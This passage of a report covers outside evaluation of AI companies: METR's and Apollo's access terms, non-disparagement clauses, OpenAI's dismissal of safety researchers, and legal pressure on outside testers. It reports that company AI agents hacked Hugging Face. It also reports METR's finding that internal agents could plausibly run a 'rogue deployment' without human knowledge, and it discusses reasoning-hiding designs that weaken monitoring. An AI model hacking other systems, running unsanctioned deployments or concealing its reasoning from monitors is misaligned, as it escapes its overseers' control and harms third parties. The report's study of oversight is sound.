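Readers can see that the benchmark trend fits METR's overall estimate and compare the scores of Anthropic's released models with outside tests. They can also see that the 12-fold productivity gain employees reported far exceeds a doubling in the pace of progress, which is a good reason not to rely on employees' impressions. But they cannot check the scores of unreleased models or judge whether METR combined the evidence sensibly. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal for such an important question.

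### What METR left out of its own accord

In the May report, METR also described how its need for good relations with companies had affected its work. It let companies leave the project without readers learning of it, at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. METR challenged redactions only if they passed "a relatively high bar", and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims about companies when the claims were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

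By that account, METR dropped a claim only if it was both weakly supported and marginal. METR listed these omissions among the effects of its working relationships, so they count as self-censorship, though of a mild kind, since a careful editor might cut such claims about any company. Outsiders can't easily assess how METR applied the test because they don't know what the claims were. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to see an awkward claim as irrelevant.

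Letting companies withdraw silently could distort the results more. Suppose five companies join a project and one withdraws after the evaluator finds serious problems there. The published report would cover only the four companies without serious problems. METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn for any reason, and that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Avoiding comparisons also withholds what a customer or regulator may most want to know, which is which company is doing worst. Some Google DeepMind scientists had described a similar reluctance to publish unfavourable comparisons, but the pressure on them came from their employer.

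METR said it stood by its claims and conclusions despite all this. Its main conclusion was that the four companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. This gives some support to METR's statement, because the conclusion flattered none of the companies, and its first part would have been an obvious thing to soften if METR had been willing to change its central message to please them.

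METR also sent the companies a draft a week before publication, to notify them rather than to ask for approval. It then made minor changes to correct errors or add information. At the top of the report, it stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An auditor similarly tells readers whether there is a problem with a company's accounts without showing them all the records. METR acknowledged that its judgment of what was important was subjective. It cut a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and did not qualify the statement to reflect those cuts.

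### Disagreeing in public

METR has criticised companies' safety claims even when those companies gave it access. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed that argument in May and wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion.

METR thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the wording unsuitable. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

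METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Without that additional evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. METR published its original review, although an evaluator that wanted to protect its relationship with the company could have reported only the agreement. It also published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, but recommended that readers use the original.

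METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects. The review did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the public report. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of another Anthropic report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and discussed the redactions in its review.

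METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of all or part of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR published the last one, which covers the automated research section of Anthropic's August report, on the same day as its own study of AI-driven research. After reading the study, Ajeya Cotra of METR said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, thezvi reports. The list includes a review of OpenAI's methodology for one set of experiments, but no similar reviews for Google or Meta. Anthropic may therefore look worse than companies that have given METR less to review.

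An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's record of its past assessments, includes a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo examined for alignment risks in February 2026. Other entries summarise results, but in this one Apollo wrote that it had declined to provide any formal assessment. A refusal is not necessarily a criticism, since the evaluator may have lacked time or good evidence, but it prevents the company from presenting the test as an endorsement.

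### "Employee-like access"

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. In negotiating terms, the companies worried that evaluators' staff might take trade secrets to rivals, and both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters reports carried by The Straits Times and by NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more flexible.

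On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions, as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

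Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators were to study this information on the public's behalf and report their reasoning.

Anthropic gives some evaluators less freedom than METR and is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third, where METR sits, have similar publication rights and much deeper access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the first tier and is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks.

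Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. Starting small makes sense if the two haven't worked together in this way before. But the arrangement also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, which will decide whether to expand those terms after seeing its work. That incentive exists even if Anthropic judges the review only on its quality.

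OpenAI followed on 16 November by announcing agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they would receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as saved versions of models, source code and training data. OpenAI gave each a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether safeguards would detect it.
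- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader test of monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

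This is less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who could have told evaluators what they had missed. thezvi adds that none of the evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

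Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why evaluators still had to negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The three know the company well, but their dismissals give them a personal reason to distrust it. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for evaluators who work inside a company, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

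### The dispute over independence

Critics say such work should not be called independent when the company being evaluated sets the terms. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams in many cases, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors may investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its account of the terms comes largely from announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators.

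Money is a smaller problem for METR than access. METR says it is funded mainly by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and declines donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months. But it uses significant amounts of free computing credits from AI companies, and only those companies can give it access to their unreleased models. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial part of that standard, but it cannot fully meet the operational part while companies decide whether to give it access.

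Evaluators had more leverage over OpenAI in November than in May. In May, companies could leave the project unnoticed, and a reader's comment under METR's summary of the May report, that evaluators need the relationship more than companies do, was plausible. By November, OpenAI needed evaluators too, because its agents had hacked another company, California was suing it, and it had signed a White House accord that committed it to independent assessments. If METR or Apollo had publicly refused its terms, OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that the remaining assessors fulfilled that commitment. Evaluators could use this leverage to demand better terms, particularly if they agreed on common minimum standards. METR had already proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

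Defenders of the current arrangements reply that limited access reveals more than none. The public would not have METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic if METR had rejected every agreement that allowed redactions. If OpenAI's account is correct, the pilot there led to repairs, even though outsiders learned little about the weaknesses. thezvi strongly criticizes OpenAI's terms but still considers the four assessments worthwhile and the partners well chosen.

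When a company restricts outside evaluators, a critical finding is fairly strong evidence of a problem, because it was reported even though the company chose the scope, staff and redactions. A clean report is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious safety problem. Suppose also that evaluators with full access would find such a problem 80% of the time, those with narrow access would find it 30% of the time, and neither would raise a false alarm. If evaluators with full access find nothing, the chance that the problem exists falls to about 17%. If those with narrow access find nothing, it falls only to about 41%.

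The main danger of limited evaluation is therefore that a company will present the second result as if it were the first. Evaluators can reduce this danger by describing what they could not examine as prominently as what they found. Apollo has kept the right to do this and says both of its reports on OpenAI will list the questions it could not assess.

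## What happens to AI company employees who speak out?

Employees of AI companies often learn of a danger before outside evaluators do, but their pay, shares and careers depend on the company they would have to criticise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both used contracts that barred employees from criticising the company even after they left. OpenAI has also fired safety researchers it accused of mishandling information. Most of the employees in these cases worked on catastrophic risk, although the dispute at DeepMind began with two people who objected to military uses of AI.

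### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies often pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, after a period of work. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke the agreement, risked losing equity that had already vested. The threat appears to date from 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry.

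A confidentiality agreement protects secrets, but a non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's also covers criticism based on public information. OpenAI's agreement also forbade former employees from mentioning that it existed. People who had signed could not explain their silence, so outsiders could take it to mean they had no concerns.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. In May he said on the forum LessWrong that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million, which would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company but did not yet know what he would say. Few people would give up so much for criticism they might never make. AIWI cites an estimate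 that more than 500 people may have signed.

On 17 May the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements. The next day Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would not take back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the provision allowing this, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. It released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban was mutual, and promised to drop it from its standard exit agreement.

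If OpenAI's account is right, neither Kokotajlo nor anyone else lost anything in the end, but the company may still have kept hundreds of people quiet with the threat of a penalty it never imposed.

Anthropic had used terms similar to OpenAI's in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. By January 2026, only Anthropic had received full marks from the Future of Life Institute for stating explicitly that its agreements could not prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

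### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that strict confidentiality agreements kept them from telling the public about risks ranging from greater inequality to human extinction. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, support open criticism and create an anonymous way to report concerns. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*).

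The last request, that companies not punish employees who go public after other processes have failed, is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee convinced of a danger would decide for themselves when those processes had failed, and might release a trade secret or hazardous information along with the warning. But if a company punishes every such release, it can keep a warning from the public by ignoring it when an employee raises it internally.

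OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. It also published a policy that prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns. AIWI warns that the policy's protections may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

The four signatories who worked at OpenAI at the time all signed the letter anonymously. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while employed at either company, and he still leads a research team at DeepMind. Two former OpenAI employees who signed, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. Criticising one company in public therefore need not end a career in the field, though the prospect of a job at a competitor does little to reassure someone who wants to stay at their current company.

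Complaints continued after the exit agreements ended. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports that in August 2024 Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI trying to publish research on the risks of AGI. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. He said that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained, and that the others had mostly given up one by one, without coordinating. He added that the majority's opinion and the company's incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside it. If he is right, each departure makes dissent a little harder for those who stay.

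### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. She said her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life and that people feared for their careers. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over the same issue, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch objected that it made no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that the law protects from retaliation. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he had raised this formally in September, without result.

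After Liguori's interview, employees in Britain checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the clause's post-employment part from its terms for new recruits.

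Under these changes, new recruits to DeepMind may not disparage Google while they work there but may do so after they leave. Existing staff still have the old contract, and if they resign they will have to rely on an executive's promise that Google will ignore it. They have asked Google to amend their contracts, but it did not say whether it would.

One employee told the Washington Post that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". British law already overrides any contract term that would stop a protected disclosure, but staff first have to judge whether their criticism qualifies. An engineer who thinks DeepMind is moving too fast, or should not work for an army, may have an opinion rather than evidence of wrongdoing. Google's managers could also change their minds, and a former employee would have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the promise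 was binding.

Google seems to gain little by keeping a clause it does not intend to use, since confidentiality terms would still protect its secrets. Amending many contracts takes some work, but OpenAI released its former staff in 2024 by sending them a memo.

Liguori and Kirsch spoke out despite the clause, and IBTimes UK reports no action by Google against either of them. Both had already decided to leave. The two current employees who spoke to the Post asked for anonymity because they feared action by the company, according to NDTV. Google says it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety and that staff can take concerns to senior leaders. One of the two current employees argued that this is not enough, because the public often learns of AI's harms only from the people who work on it.

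### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, soon identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

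All three were concerned about losing the ability to read an AI model's reasoning. Since late 2024 OpenAI has built models that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read these steps to see how an AI agent decides what to do, and OpenAI's staff used them to investigate the Hugging Face hack. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, with Wang among its coauthors, that urged companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Newer designs could let a model reason for longer while writing less down. The details of such designs are among a company's most valuable secrets, so researchers who want competitors to agree not to use these designs have to work close to information their employer most wants to protect.

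Much of what the public knows about the dismissals comes from a later Wall Street Journal investigation, which relies partly on the researchers' own accounts. Hindustan Times republished it as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Wang, sign a letter calling for slower development |
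| Summer | Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafts a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni shares a link to it with about two dozen colleagues |
| August | Balesni writes a similar proposal and says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. METR publishes its report on the hack, with Korbak as its technical contact at OpenAI and Greenblatt as a contractor |
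| 1 September | The news site The Information reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a new technique that reveals less of its reasoning |
| Later in September | OpenAI announces an internal investigation into the leak. Its security team questions the three, among others, and asks them to unlock their personal phones |
| About a week after the phone checks | OpenAI dismisses the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. |
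| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals |
| 8 October | The three publish an open letter |
| 9 October | OpenAI replies on X |

### What the researchers and OpenAI say

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details of what he had said or when. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. He had exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

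Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Investigators told him they suspected Greenblatt was the leaker and asked to see the two men's Signal chats. Both Balesni and Korbak say that managers cited disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

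OpenAI gave Wang a different reason for her dismissal, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had granted her the access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal, but the department did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, but did not explain what was.

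In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety and oversight committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking the Astra story, which they argued had harmed their own effort to get companies to agree on limits. They wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry while the inquiry was under way. They had heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them. They urged the company to keep its promise to outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

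OpenAI replied that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. In the full statement, carried by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They declined to give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, but promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. In an internal memo, a research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

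### What outsiders can establish

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, that Korbak's work included dealing with METR, and that he used Signal. Neither disputes that OpenAI had once given Wang access to the executive's inbox. They disagree about whether the three gave confidential information to outsiders, whether they broke the rules in force at the time, and whether OpenAI used the rules as a pretext.

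OpenAI says it found a breach of trust but has not described it, so outsiders cannot check the claim. They also cannot read messages that Signal has deleted, which makes disappearing messages poor evidence of either wrongdoing or innocence. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

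OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate, because someone had apparently told a reporter about the design of its newest model. Anthropic also does not let its staff share model architectures with METR. OpenAI had tolerated plenty of criticism before. The letter calling for slower development had 394 signatures from OpenAI employees, and no report suggests that the company dismissed people merely for signing. Korbak had once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This tolerance counts against the simplest version of the pretext theory, that OpenAI dismissed anyone who criticised it.

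It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim, made by two of the three dismissed employees, that OpenAI objected to how they dealt with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the employees' work with an evaluator, which suggests that it included some of that work. However, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident when it described a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI may have found separate violations by each person, or it may have decided to remove the three and then looked for reasons. The timing fits either account, because the leak inquiry came just after the three had pressed their concerns most actively.

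The case for a pretext would be much stronger with evidence that OpenAI kept employees who had no record of safety advocacy after the investigation found disappearing messages on their phones. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing with evidence that it dismissed such employees too, or that the three had shared a specific secret.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had faced similar accusations two and a half years earlier. In April 2024, after another internal investigation, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how humans could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Izmailov had also worked on that team before moving to other research.

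Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI let him go after he shared a safety document with outside researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). He claims that this was a pretext and that he lost his job for taking security concerns to the board. thezvi finds that claim credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information, and the researchers described contact with outside experts. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for, whereas the three say nobody has given them a written explanation. thezvi observes that OpenAI's openness with Aschenbrenner made it look worse in 2024 and may have influenced its conduct in 2026. A company that withholds its reasons avoids an embarrassing argument about one document, but its remaining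 staff have to guess what could get them fired.

Two similar cases do not prove that OpenAI singles out safety researchers. OpenAI has published no figures on how many people in other teams it dismisses for leaks. Safety researchers also have more reason than most engineers to talk to evaluators, academics and competitors, so a strict rule on outside contact would affect them most even if OpenAI enforced it evenly.

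### Responses from Congress and California

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the first report on 1 October by saying that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October he led a letter from twenty House Democrats asking OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked it to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

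"Whistleblower" is an awkward term for the three, who say they disclosed nothing confidential and were doing their jobs. If so, they suffered an injustice, but they may not have made the kind of report that whistleblower laws protect.

The lawmakers also said that, months before the Hugging Face hack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the hack more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees had apparently found an important gap. Constantin describes no penalty against them, so managers seem to have overruled the warning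 without punishing them.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development above safety, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit is about the danger to the public, not the dismissals, but it could bring out internal documents on how the company handled its employees' warnings. The three researchers do not appear to have sued OpenAI.

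### Why the dismissals can silence others

Employees who saw the three leave don't know whether OpenAI had a good reason. Suppose one of them is 70% confident that it did, and sees a 30% chance that OpenAI punishes ordinary contact with outside safety researchers. If talking to such a researcher would carry a 5% risk of dismissal in that case, the employee's overall risk is 1.5%. For someone with $2 million in pay and equity to lose, that is an expected loss of $30,000. If the conversation makes an AI system safer, most of the benefit goes to other people. Even an employee who largely believes OpenAI therefore has a personal reason to keep quiet.

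OpenAI could reduce this fear by explaining itself, but thezvi accepts that there can be legal, ethical and practical reasons not to discuss former employees in public. OpenAI could still give the three its reasons in writing and let them decide whether to publish. Balesni has invited OpenAI to do so but predicted that it would not, because he considers the stated reasons a pretext.

There is little direct evidence of a chilling effect. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He was describing private conversations and has a stake in the dispute. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented publicly on the dismissals, which may reflect fear or ordinary caution about a personnel matter. OpenAI says spirited and highly critical debates about safety still take place every day.

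Unclear rules make the problem worse. Employees cannot tell from the public accounts whether the offence was using Signal, turning on disappearing messages, talking to Greenblatt, or something in the messages themselves. They could keep working with evaluators through Slack if they knew that only Signal was forbidden, but because they have to guess, they may avoid outsiders altogether. The phone checks also gave staff reason to worry that the company might ask to read their private conversations.

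Companies can set clearer rules. When Anthropic gave METR access to its systems in October, it told employees to share information with the evaluators except in certain categories. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, sets out protocols for the company's own outside assessors, including a section on discussions with employees. Those protocols cover formal assessments, but Balesni's contact with Greenblatt was about a proposal for the whole industry. Unless OpenAI has issued separate rules internally, a colleague who wants to continue that work still has to guess what is allowed.

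## What can companies do to researchers they do not employ?

A company cannot dismiss an outside researcher, but it can close the researcher's account, cut off access to data, or go to court. Invited evaluators negotiate a contract before they start, while most other outsiders have only the terms of service that every customer accepts. In the best-documented cases, companies cut off data or sued over research on present harms, mostly on social media. OpenAI, by contrast, subpoenaed small nonprofits that campaign over how companies govern advanced AI. Outsiders who test AI models study both present harms and catastrophic risks.

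### Terms of service and account bans

To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon, a tester has to ask it. That request usually breaks the company's usage policy, and therefore its terms of service, so the company can close the account or take legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the terms of leading developers in March 2024. They found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many of the methods outsiders had used to expose weaknesses in released models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

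The clearest example of a ban involves the image generator company Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen found that the company's model had what Southen and a coauthor called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts. It also added a threat to its terms to "come find" users who knowingly infringe someone's copyright and cost the company money. That clause could cover a tester who deliberately prompts the model to copy a film still, although it doesn't mention research. The safe harbor paper, which Southen coauthored, does not give Midjourney's reasons for the suspensions.

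Longpre and colleagues also know of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspended accounts during public interest research, but withhold the details to keep the researchers anonymous. They add that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. Even a small chance of a ban can matter, because a researcher may need the same account for several other projects. Longpre and colleagues say some testers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Others choose milder tests, such as attacks that produce text instead of disturbing images, or share their results only with close contacts. This account comes from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone the terms had deterred altogether.

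The bans may also affect which models outsiders examine. Researchers could download Meta's Llama models and test them on their own computers, so Meta could not stop them by suspending their accounts. Much of the outside research concentrated on Llama for this reason, and on OpenAI's models because they were capable and widely used. If researchers have published few flaws in a company's models, those models may be safer, or they may just be harder to test.

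A banned researcher has few ways to respond. In 2024 researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Courts may not help either. In October 2026 a US appeals court rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account (Konnath, 2026, *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*). The judges held that Section 230, a law protecting websites that host other people's content, shielded Meta because it had acted as a publisher. The ruling may not cover an AI company that bans a tester, because the company is not obviously acting as a publisher.

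### Loss of data access

Researchers who study a social network depend on its owner for data. In the mid-2010s most platforms let them collect it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Companies restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

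In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive. The researchers, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. This let the researchers study how advertisers chose their audiences. Facebook had demanded in October 2020 that they stop, but they continued. Facebook never had to justify itself to a judge, because it only threatened further action and closed accounts. It did not sue the Observatory, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that it did.

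Facebook said it was protecting the privacy of people who had not agreed to take part, and cited its obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Privacy was a reasonable concern after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which had also begun with someone collecting data for research. But an FTC official replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, so it did not require Facebook to act as it did.

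Companies can also set terms that researchers cannot meet. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X ended affordable data access for academics and told some of them to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

Even a rule meant to protect users' privacy can distort research. Platforms typically require researchers to delete any post that the platform has removed. Platforms remove the most extreme posts, so a study that follows the rule will underestimate how much harmful material users saw. Researchers can avoid the API by scraping, which means collecting public pages with automated tools. But those who rely on both methods may hesitate to publish scraped data for fear of losing access to the API.

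### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law, lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or beyond what is allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets companies sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Neither law mentions AI models. A company could argue that a jailbreak counts as unauthorised access or gets around a technical lock, although Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis is complicated.

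OpenAI made a similar argument after the New York Times sued it for copyright infringement and used tests of its model as evidence. OpenAI tried to have claims dismissed partly by alleging that this testing amounted to hacking. It was defending itself against a wealthy newspaper, not attacking a researcher, but a graduate student who had used similar prompts could reasonably worry about the allegation.

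The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it covers research on security flaws more clearly than tests for biased or hateful answers.

In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit narrowly read the CFAA, an anti-hacking law, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's agent had browsed Amazon's site through a user's own browser, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. The judges held that on these facts the user, not Perplexity, gained "access" to Amazon's computers, and they were reluctant to stretch the law to a new situation. That reluctance should help testers, but the holding on access may not, because a researcher who directs an automated testing tool would be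 the user. Mondaq expects platforms to rely more on their terms of service and on technical barriers, the obstacles testers already face most often.

### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, headed by Imran Ahmed, whom the State Department later tried to deport. The centre had reported that X failed to act on hate speech and sometimes boosted it. X accused the centre of scraping posts, which the site's terms forbid. Its claims included breach of contract and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports the centre. X also claimed that the centre and its co-defendant, the European Climate Foundation, had interfered with X's contract with another company. X blamed the centre for "tens of millions of dollars"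 in lost advertising, YubaNet reports.

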